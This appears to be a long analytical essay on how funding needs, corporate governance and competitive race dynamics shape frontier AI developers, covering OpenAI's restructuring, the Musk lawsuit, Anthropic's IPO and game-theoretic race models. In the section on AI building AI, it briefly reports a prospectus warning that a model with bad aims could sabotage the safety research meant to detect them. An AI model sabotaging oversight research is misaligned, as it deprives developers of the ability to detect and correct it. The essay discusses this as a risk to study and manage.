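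Musk wanted control of the new company. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman emailed him their worry that he "could become a dictator", as Axios recounts. Musk replied that he had had enough. He told them to start something of their own or keep OpenAI a non-profit, and said he would stop funding it until they had committed to stay. He later suggested folding OpenAI into Tesla, whose revenue might have paid for the compute. The others refused, and he left the board in February 2018. That December he wrote to them that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year and that even several hundred million would not be enough.

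These exchanges are good evidence that compute drove the search for capital. People who later fought each other in court agreed about it at the time, more than a year before OpenAI had anything to sell. But the loop does not explain why they cared so much about control. Altman testified that they started OpenAI partly because they thought no one person should control AGI, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk and Altman also both wanted to be chief executive.

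In March 2019 OpenAI, which said it expected to need billions of dollars for computing and talent, created a company that could take investors' money but answered to the non-profit's board. The company capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first of them, and anything above the cap would go to the non-profit. A cap this high would matter only if OpenAI succeeded on an enormous scale, which was the outcome the founders had in mind. If AGI came to produce a large part of the world's wealth, most of OpenAI's share would belong to the non-profit.

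Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and had committed $13 billion by 2023. Musk's lawyers later argued that OpenAI had turned the non-profit into a "shell" by moving its employees and intellectual property into the company.

### The board crisis of November 2023

Formally, the non-profit's board could overrule everyone else. Its directors owed their duty to OpenAI's mission rather than to investors, and Microsoft had no seat on the board. On 17 November 2023 the board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

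Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Texts produced at the trial show Altman pleading to attend board meetings and the directors refusing, and the trial also confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a merger during those days, according to Axios. Altman was back within five days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to fire him, lost their seats.

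The board kept its legal right to dismiss the chief executive, but it could not run OpenAI without the company's staff or Microsoft's data centres. Microsoft was ready to hire the staff, and if they had left, the directors would have controlled a company with almost no employees. Commercial funding can therefore weaken a non-profit's control even when its charter stays the same.

Money was only part of the reason the board lost, and a better-prepared board might have won. The board explained its decision badly, even to employees, many of whom trusted Altman. It had also fired him over his candour rather than over a plan to slow development, so the crisis didn't test whether staff and investors would accept a costly decision made for safety. A pending sale of employees' shares gave staff a financial reason to want him back, but they might have wanted him back anyway.

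### Removing the cap

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring in which the non-profit would give up control of the business. The following May, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it announced that the non-profit would keep control. In October 2025 the capped-profit company became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and received about 26% of its shares. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

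The new structure has no cap on profits. Altman wrote to employees in May 2025 that the caps made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong AI companies. Investors also had leverage. SoftBank, which led a $40 billion funding round that year, had reserved the right to invest less if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of December.

The cost of compute only partly explains this change, because Microsoft had invested $13 billion with the caps in place. OpenAI removed them when it needed much larger sums and had to compete for them with companies that offered investors unlimited returns. The Foundation gave up its claim on everything above the caps in exchange for ordinary shares and a right to more if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. It probably gains from this trade if OpenAI is merely a very successful company, but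 it will probably receive less than under the 2019 terms if OpenAI becomes as valuable as its founders thought AGI might make it.

### What the Musk verdict decided

Musk sued in 2024, about a year and a half after he started xAI. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly, and Microsoft of helping OpenAI do it. He wanted the court to remove both men, dismantle the for-profit company and order the defendants to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's foundation. OpenAI answered that it had never promised to remain a non-profit forever, that Musk had supported a for-profit arm himself, and that his donations had been unconditional.

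The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, a nine-member advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had filed his claims too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted that finding and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Neither she nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk's lawyer said they would appeal.

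According to Michigan Public, the finding indicates that the jury thought Musk had noticed the conduct he complained of more than three years before he sued. If he had, a well-informed outsider could see by 2021 where OpenAI was going, which gives modest support to the view that the company changed fairly openly. A change made openly could still be unlawful, and an appeal court might send the case back for a decision on that.

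### How Anthropic tried to limit investors' power

Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI's capped-profit company. They had no charity to convert, and they made Anthropic a public benefit corporation from the start. This form lets directors put safety ahead of profit but gives them wide discretion over when to do so. WPXI notes that few public benefit corporations have sold shares to the public, and that those that have are much smaller than Anthropic.

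They also created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect most of its board, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. A single special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes in most shareholder votes, however many shares the public buys. If the group holding this share includes fewer than three founders for 90 days in a row, the share lapses after a 450-day transition.

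The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) objected that public shareholders would have no voice and would have to trust the founders to do right by humanity. Zvi Mowshowitz is more worried about Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, because the founders and employees together can overrule it. He thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The Trust is hard to assess from outside because it has never publicly opposed the founders.

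Investors accepted these terms. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, above OpenAI's for the first time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Its shares began trading on 19 November after the largest public offering in history, and the company ended the day worth $1.75 trillion.

Anthropic's accounts are evidence against the idea that it must rush because it needs cash. By the end of June the company had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to pay for a long delay. The founders' voting share meant that outside shareholders could not have stopped one, so if Anthropic is moving too fast, the founders cannot plausibly blame a shareholder revolt.

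The founders can still face pressure for returns in other ways. Anthropic has to pay for the compute it has contracted whether or not it has a new model to sell. Zvi, who counts the commitments more broadly and puts them at about $800 billion, expects the company to need still more. A company that depends on future fundraising has to care what investors think even when they lack the votes to control it, and employees who hold shares also care about the share price.

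OpenAI has kept more distance from the stock market, at least for now. In September 2026 Altman said that "given everything happening with safety" it would be ill-advised to go public that year. The Hindustan Times analysis treated this mostly as a dig at Anthropic, since OpenAI had already indicated that it would probably not be ready until 2027. OpenAI would have given up little by forgoing a listing it was not ready for.

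### AI that helps build AI

Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares, describes a second loop inside the first, in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. The company calls this "closing the loop". Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and that the amount of code per engineer over the summer was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Claude also runs experiments, produces training data and carries out safety audits.

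Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that in April 2026 the value of Claude usage by Anthropic's own staff, at customer prices, overtook the company's spending on personnel, excluding shares. Anthropic told investors that the compute its staff use "compounds these gains" by speeding up development and strengthening its lead.

Better models used to help a developer mainly by bringing in revenue, which paid for more compute. Now they also do research. Good researchers are scarce and slow to hire, but a company with enough chips can run thousands more copies of Claude within days. Money therefore buys progress more directly, and a developer with less money falls behind in research as well as in training. Zvi concludes that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces stronger ones, is Anthropic's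 core business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

The amount of code overstates the effect. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled, not risen 45-fold. A doubling is still serious, and Anthropic's safety policy treats it that way. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that on 2 November Anthropic told investors it might imminently reach the policy's threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build, rather than those it already had. Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, citing Gizmodo, reports that an update on 10 November treated the threshold as already met.

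Anthropic warned investors that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A model with bad aims could therefore sabotage the work meant to detect those aims. The company also told investors that its measurements arrive late, so it might notice a sharp acceleration only after it had happened. It does not expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build successive frontier models without meaningful human oversight. But it wrote that its safety work should let it get substantially more out of Claude in developing new models, so it presents the danger as something to manage while it speeds up.

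Safety research competes for the same chips. Anthropic acknowledges this, but its prospectus gives no figure for what it spends on safety. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that about 6% of the computing power for Anthropic's AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July. Much safety research needs less compute than training does, so a low share does not prove neglect. But if AI is going to do most of the research, the division of compute increasingly determines how much safety research gets done.

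### Can a developer avoid the loop?

Safe Superintelligence has tried to fund its research without selling products. Ilya Sutskever founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, and said that its business model would protect safety and progress from short-term commercial pressure. It raised $1 billion that September and another $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion, without a product or any revenue. An AI developer can therefore sometimes raise capital without a product, at least for a few years.

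Few others could get the same terms. Investors were betting on Sutskever, one of the best-known researchers in the field, and on a return large enough to justify a long wait. They will get that return only if the company builds something far more capable than humans. This funding removes the pressure to release a chatbot every few months, but it may make it harder for the company to conclude that superintelligence is too dangerous to build.

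The $3 billion would have covered only about two months of Anthropic's compute in early 2026. Sutskever argued in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the gap was smaller than it looked, because the larger companies spend much of their compute on serving customers. He also thought the field once again needed new ideas more than scale. If he is right, a developer can do important work without entering the loop. His company had not fully tested this by then, because it had not released a model that anyone could compare with frontier models. Sutskever also said in the interview that he might change the company's plan of releasing nothing before superintelligence, partly because it could be useful for people to see powerful AI at work. That reason is not financial, but a release would also bring the company closer to selling products.

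DeepMind instead relied on its parent company for money. Google used its advertising income to fund years of research that brought in little revenue, but this ended when ChatGPT threatened the advertising business. A rich owner can shield a developer from customers and investors for a long time, but only as long as the owner's own business seems secure.

### Whether there was any other way

The defence of commercial funding is that work on frontier models costs more than any charity can give, that governments were not offering to pay for it, and that a developer that refused investors' money would soon have been studying outdated systems. Musk's emails support this argument, since he doubted that OpenAI could matter without billions a year and proposed attaching it to Tesla. Anthropic makes a related argument to investors, that making AI safer requires making it more powerful, which The Business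 Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models* calls a paradox.

Critics reply that OpenAI chose to work at this scale. Michigan Public reports that its founders wanted a for-profit arm "in order to be competitive", but a research institute does not have to compete. With the $130 million it had, OpenAI could have studied how to make learning systems safe, published the results and pressed governments to act. It could also have built small models and tested larger ones that other companies had trained. Some non-profits, including METR, now do this kind of work.

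The defenders are right about the cost of frontier development. Nobody has shown how a charity could train a model like Claude or GPT-6, and Safe Superintelligence has not shown that a few billion dollars is enough. A developer that has decided to be at the frontier therefore needs commercial money, but this does not justify that decision or every later concession to investors. Anthropic raised more than $140 billion without giving investors control, so OpenAI may have had more room to bargain in 2025 than it used.

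The decision to enter also limited later decisions. In 2017 OpenAI's founders could have stayed small by giving up some ambition. A developer that owes hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres it has not yet used can no longer become a small research institute, even if everyone who works there would like it to. People who join such a company inherit a choice that others made when it was much easier to choose differently.

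## How a race makes cautious developers go faster

By mid-2026 Anthropic had enough cash to survive a long delay, and its founders had enough votes to impose one. Such a developer can still have a reason to hurry, because its rivals may not wait. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why such coordination is hard.

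The usual explanation is race dynamics, in which rivals' speed gives each developer a reason to go faster or take more risk than it would alone. The strength of that reason depends on the danger, the size of the prize and what each developer expects the others to do.

### Two labs and a payoff table

Suppose two equally strong labs can each go slowly or race. If both go slowly, neither gains on the other and the danger is negligible, so each scores 0. If either races, there is some risk of a catastrophe, in which case each lab loses 90 points. If no catastrophe happens, the lab that finishes first gains 10 points and the other loses 10. A lab that races against a slow rival always finishes first, while two racing labs are equally likely to finish first.

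| Average score | Catastrophe risk of 8% | Catastrophe risk of 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 0 each | 0 each |
| Only one races | +2.0 for the racer, −16.4 for the other | −2.0 for the racer, −19.6 for the other |
| Both race | −7.2 each | −10.8 each |

When the risk is 8%, a lab does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It scores 2 instead of 0 if the rival goes slowly, and −7.2 instead of −16.4 if the rival races. Both labs therefore race and score −7.2, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both went slowly. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so even if the labs promise each other to go slowly, each still gains by breaking the promise.

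When the risk is 12%, racing against a slow rival loses 2 points, so a lab that expects its rival to hold back will hold back too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Mutual restraint is now stable, but so is mutual racing, because a lab still does better by racing if it expects its rival to race.

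The game changes at a risk of 10%, where a 90% chance of gaining 10 exactly offsets a 10% chance of losing 90. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives the general threshold as W / (W + D), where W is the gain from winning and D is the loss from a catastrophe. For someone who thinks a catastrophe would be 99 times as bad as winning would be good, the threshold is 1%. Above that, they should want to hold back if their rival does too. The post notes that Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, and concludes that an agreement not to build superintelligence is feasible given what industry leaders themselves believe.

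That conclusion depends on how much they value winning. One commenter noted that for an individual, getting superintelligence soon could mean living almost forever instead of dying of old age. For someone who thinks winning would be as good as a catastrophe would be bad, the threshold is 50%. The answers Hassabis and Amodei gave in January don't show which game they think they are in, because people in a prisoner's dilemma also want everyone to stop.

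Even in a stag hunt, where each lab does best if both go slowly, a lab facing a 12% risk should go slowly only if it is more than 81% sure that its rival will too.

The example also shows why caution may not slow a lab down. A lab that counts catastrophe as −190 instead of −90 will hold back if its rival does too and the risk is above 5%. But if its rival is already racing, catastrophe is equally likely whether or not the lab joins in, so its choice depends only on the prize. This assumes that a second racer adds no risk. With the original numbers, joining would have to raise the risk from 12% to almost 22% before the lab preferred to stay out.

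### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams get ahead by skimping on precautions. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

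A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Gain and cost balance when

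s = μ / (en)

or at total safety, if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so half of all races end in disaster. Five teams choose 0.2, and 80% end in disaster. Halving the enmity between two teams brings them back to total safety.

Developers can have enmity in this sense without disliking their rivals. OpenAI's founders thought that no single person should control AGI, so a rival's success could have troubled them even if the rival's AI worked perfectly. People with strong views about who should control AI may therefore race harder than people who only want a return on their money.

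The model's most surprising result is about information. For two teams, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability matters a lot (μ = 2), full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Capability matters a lot (μ = 2), half enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Capability matters little (μ = 0.5), half enmity | 50% | 78% | 67% |

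A team that doesn't know how strong it is chooses a safety level that suits the average case. Once it learns that it is weak, it knows it can win only by taking risks. If capabilities are public, the leader also knows the gap, Δ, between itself and the runner-up. The runner-up can overtake by dropping its own safety level just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's. Overtaking gives the runner-up a payoff of about s − Δ, while letting the leader win gives it s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity between the teams. The runner-up stays back only if s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level. With full enmity (e = 1) and a gap of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

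The bottom row of the table is an exception. When capability matters little and enmity is moderate, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, although ignorance is still safest. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust and merging teams, because having fewer teams reduces danger in most versions of the model.

### What a month of delay costs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a quantitative model of a race between three labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends a fixed 5% of its compute on safety research and decides how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers. In this model, delay usually lowers the danger because safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a slower lab knows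 more about safety by the time it reaches each level of capability.

Two forces make the labs hurry, and one is competition for a commercial prize. A one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a lab that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with 33% if all three were level. The labs as a group gain nothing by racing, because one of them gets the prize however fast they all go.

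The other force is the hazard externality, the risk that one lab's speed imposes on others. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, but each lab considers only a third of the danger its own speed adds.

A month's delay costs a racing lab about 2.75% of its expected payoff. Of this, 0.25 points come from getting its money later and 2.5 from worse odds of winning the prize. Since the lab counts only a third of the benefit, it accepts the delay only if a month would lower the industry's cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added together) by three times as much, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule that binds all three labs, nobody's odds change and all of the benefit counts. The labs then accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25%. In symbols, a racing lab accepts the delay when

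V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

and labs under a common rule accept it when V ≥ r. V is the hazard that a month's delay removes, N the number of labs and r the monthly discount rate. κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake.

| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
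| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs compete, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

One lab acting alone can achieve only about a quarter of the reduction in catastrophe risk that a common rule would bring. If it cuts its capability research to the 0.06% that the rule would set, it removes nearly all the danger from its own models, but those models account for only a third of the total. The other two labs still compete with each other, and they cut their research only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%.

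Requiring more safety research has a similar weakness. If every lab had to spend 25% of its compute on safety, racing labs would raise their capability research to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. For this reason, Gan doesn't expect the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to slow the race. This voluntary agreement from September 2026 provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

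The 18 months is an input to Gan's model. He took it, along with the 75% risk, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, and adjusted the strength of the contest until the labs in the model chose to do so. The prize's share of the stakes is also an assumption. From these inputs, the model calculates how much more slowly the same labs would go under a common rule.

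The relative importance of the two forces is also uncertain. Each force magnifies the other, so the contest's share of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule depends on which force is removed first. Its share is 91% if the contest is removed first, but 39% if the hazard externality is. When Gan starts from a 25% risk instead of 75%, these shares fall to 69% and 20%, and the hazard externality becomes the larger cause on average.

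In some cases the model can't reproduce the assumed race. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, or the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%, no strength of contest makes labs settle on 50%. The second limit matters because the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median risks of 5% to 10%. At those levels, impatience and the hazard externality would push labs past 50% even without the contest. Gan answers that the risk during a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates.

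The common rule is also extreme, since spending 0.06% of compute on research is close to stopping. The model leaves out revenue from customers during the takeoff period and the benefits of AI to everyone outside the labs, both of which would favour going faster. The direction of its result is therefore more believable than the figure of 69 months.

### Can rivals slow down without an agreement?

The labs in Gan's model choose one speed and keep to it, but real labs watch each other and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. In this model, danger arises only when the leading firm's capability exceeds the level that can be managed safely with that knowledge.

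In their model g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α is how strongly a firm's profit rises with its own capability, and β is how strongly it falls with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard, and find three ranges:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and they cannot sustain a safe pace.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and a safe pace are stable.
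- Above (1 − g)α, all-out racing is no longer stable, but a safe pace is.

The middle range resembles the stag hunt. In one of the model's examples from this range, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit instead of 0.3448. That 1.5% loss is enough to keep a firm that cares only about profit from slowing down. A founder who also cares about other things could easily accept it, so a cautious developer may have more freedom to slow down than a model of pure profit-seekers implies.

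Secrecy makes restraint harder. Suppose a firm can hide a new model for six months, and safety progresses at half the firms' top speed. If the firm secretly races while its rival keeps pace with safety, it gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before the rival can react. Seeing what a rival is doing therefore lets a lab hold back without being surprised by such a lead. The finding that information is dangerous concerns knowledge of how strong a rival is, which can tempt a lab to gamble. An outside inspector would probably reveal some of both kinds of information.

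*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed. Beyond a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In a summary from UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This could be one reason some leaders warn about AI and ask for regulation while spending billions on developing it. They may want rules that bind everyone because such rules would ease the pressure to race.

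Gan's results also get worse with more labs, with the probability of catastrophe rising from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four. The models differ more on how much one lab's caution would slow the others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm credibly commits to caution, its rivals should slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only slightly, and if the prize were smaller, they could respond to a little restraint by speeding up. In both models, the commitment has to be believable. Rivals have little reason to slow down if a lab can later drop its promise, as Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

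### People in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how 338 people recruited online behaved in such a race. Each person played a company racing against one other. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

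The winner got a bonus worth £2, but a winner who had chosen Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. For someone who always chose Unsafe, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The results did not support the researchers' predictions that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, or that their willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, would affect how often they chose Unsafe.

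The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. After an opponent chose Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing it in the next round were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times higher, depending on the analysis. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect was statistically significant in only one version of the analysis, and barely (p = 0.048). It did not hold after players had chosen Unsafe themselves. The researchers found both patterns by exploring the data after their original predictions had failed.

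The experiment provides little evidence about how AI companies behave. The participants risked only their own small winnings, so their choices put no one else in danger. Everyone had a rival, so there is no way to tell how people would have played without one. At a maximum risk of 10%, two players who always chose Unsafe would earn slightly more on average than two who always chose Safe, so some of the unsafe play was sensible. Companies, unlike the participants, also have lawyers, boards and months to decide. Still, the results modestly support the idea that one competitor's haste encourages another's.

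### Shortened tests and hurried releases

Evidence from the companies is more direct, but much of it comes from anonymous employees. ChatGPT's success led Google to rush the release of Bard. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests for its GPT-4o model into one week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI presented the model the day before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners.

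In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine its latest models. One tester had had six months to examine GPT-4, which was released in 2023. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

Automation could explain much of the reduction in testing time, so shorter tests aren't necessarily worse. But some problems take time to find. A person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

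*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) gives a way to estimate how much less likely weaker tests are to detect a dangerous AI system. In the simplest version of its model, the chance of noticing that a system has passed a danger threshold is 1 − e^(−rd), where e is about 2.718, r is the sensitivity of the tests and d is how far past the threshold the system is. If r × d is 2, testers notice 86% of the time. With tests half as sensitive, they notice 63% of the time. The paper names competition between labs as one cause of poor testing, but its evidence for this is theoretical.

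The reports about OpenAI suggest, but do not prove, that competition shortened its testing. Companies also set launch dates to please customers and investors, and might do so even without rivals. Competition does not always keep developers from slowing down. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, and Anthropic postponed a training run, although both faced strong rivals.

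### Objections to the race account

One objection is that the market already rewards safety. Customers avoid models that leak data or give dangerous advice, and injured people can sue. These incentives probably explain a good deal of companies' safety work, but they work best for harms that are common enough for customers to notice and small enough for a company to pay for.

An AI developer could pay for only a small part of the damage from a large catastrophe. Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. If an AI disaster cost the world $100 trillion, the company's entire value would cover less than 2% of the damage. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) concludes that the race will stop only if developers bear the cost of ruin themselves, and calculates how much liability that would take. No court could collect damages after human extinction, so the law would have to make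 developers pay earlier, perhaps through fines for near misses or compulsory insurance. Insurance may be hard to arrange, since Anthropic warns in its prospectus of a catastrophic incident that no insurer would cover.

Another objection is that there may be no single winner. Customers switch easily between models, prices fall quickly, and models that anyone can download trail the best closed ones by only a few months. In such a market, a lead is soon lost and isn't worth much risk. Gan's model partly supports this. If a lead improves a lab's odds only half as much, three racing labs cut their capability research from 50% to 8%. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 49%, which is still far above the 6% under a common rule.

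Easy switching makes a lead less valuable, but it also makes falling behind more dangerous, because customers can leave. A small lead could also grow into a lasting one if AI systems take over most AI research. Both points weaken the objection further. In Gan's model, doubling the importance of a lead pushes labs to the maximum possible research share and raises the probability of catastrophe to 81%.

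Still, under the model, developers have little excuse for refusing short delays. If a lab that was even with two rivals fell six weeks behind them, about the length of Anthropic's postponement, its chance of winning would fall only from 33% to 31%.

Critics also argue that talk of a race helps to create one. This is true in a stag hunt, where a lab races only because it expects its rival to. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models firms that can't restart development once they stop and don't know whether their rival is the kind that never stops. The outcome depends heavily on trust. If trust is low, both firms race until there is a disaster. If it is moderate, they may stop at once or race to the end. If it is high, two reasonable firms are very unlikely to race forever. Being able to see quickly that a rival has stopped usually helps, but it can also tempt each firm to wait for the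 other to stop first.

The reply is that a lab can't create trust just by deciding to trust its rival. If the rival is racing, a lab that slows down gets the worst score in the payoff table. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab scores higher by racing whatever its rival does. This reply is weaker the more dangerous a developer thinks the technology is. If the risk in the payoff example is 30%, a lab should hold back as long as it sees at least a 26% chance that its rival will do the same. A developer who believes the danger is that great can't justify racing just by saying it is unsure of its rivals.

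## The argument that careful developers should lead

The race models mostly treat the competing laboratories as equally careful, but most of the laboratories' founders believed that a less careful developer would win if they stayed out. This belief gives even someone very worried about safety a reason to race.

Their argument has four premises:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whatever any one developer does.
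2. The developers at the frontier shape how everyone else builds it.
3. One more careful developer speeds up progress only a little.
4. A careful developer will stay careful when it matters.

If all four are true, the world is safer with the careful developer at the frontier than without it. Part of this reasoning is the counterfactual argument that taking part does little harm because others would do the same work anyway.

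### From DeepMind to Safe Superintelligence

DeepMind's founders worried about AI before they had competitors. Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligence and gave talks about its dangers. Hassabis has said that as developers get close to superintelligence, it might be best to pause and study their systems in detail. A 2022 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten discussed why people who feared AI so rarely opposed the companies building it. The post speculated that DeepMind had hoped to gather the best researchers in one careful company, which could then check its work without rushing. That plan could succeed only if nobody started a serious competitor.

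OpenAI's founders started the lab because they did not trust DeepMind or its owner, Google. On 25 May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first." The email, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman then ran, with a non-profit holding the technology for the world. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that Brockman and Sutskever recalled Musk's concern that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, "could create an AGI dictatorship."

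Altman also planned a safeguard, which he described to Musk in a November 2015 email that OpenAI later published. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and researchers' contracts would refer to the rule.

Anthropic's founders then applied the argument to OpenAI. They said they had left to build a company that put safety first from the ground up, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. In *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic wrote that it was founded because AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, "but we aren't confident it will go well." The argument also helped Anthropic raise money. It announced $580 million of funding in 2022, and Astral Codex Ten wrote that most of it came from rationalists and effective altruists who found the safety pitch convincing.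 The two movements overlap, and both take AI risk seriously.

Musk used a version of the argument against OpenAI too. In 2023 he posted that AGI was a "significantly higher risk than nuclear weapons," according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Says He's Been 'Sounding the Alarm' on AI*. That March he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest experiments for six months, and by July he had announced xAI. He said he wanted a "maximum truth-seeking AI" as an alternative to OpenAI's and Google's, and reasoned that a machine curious about the universe would find humans too interesting to destroy. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, which he announced a month after leaving OpenAI, planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping its safety work ahead.

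Musk, Sutskever and the founders of Anthropic had all held senior positions at OpenAI before deciding to compete with it. People who had worked inside a supposedly careful laboratory repeatedly concluded that it was not careful enough, or at least that they would do better. This is evidence against the premise that careful developers stay careful. Some of them had other reasons to leave, which weakens the evidence; Musk, for example, had wanted to control OpenAI himself.

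### What one more careful laboratory does to the risk

Suppose two laboratories are equally likely to build AGI first, and whichever does has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. A more careful founder then starts a third laboratory, which would have a 15% chance of causing one if it were first. If all three are now equally likely to be first, the overall risk falls from 30% to 25%.

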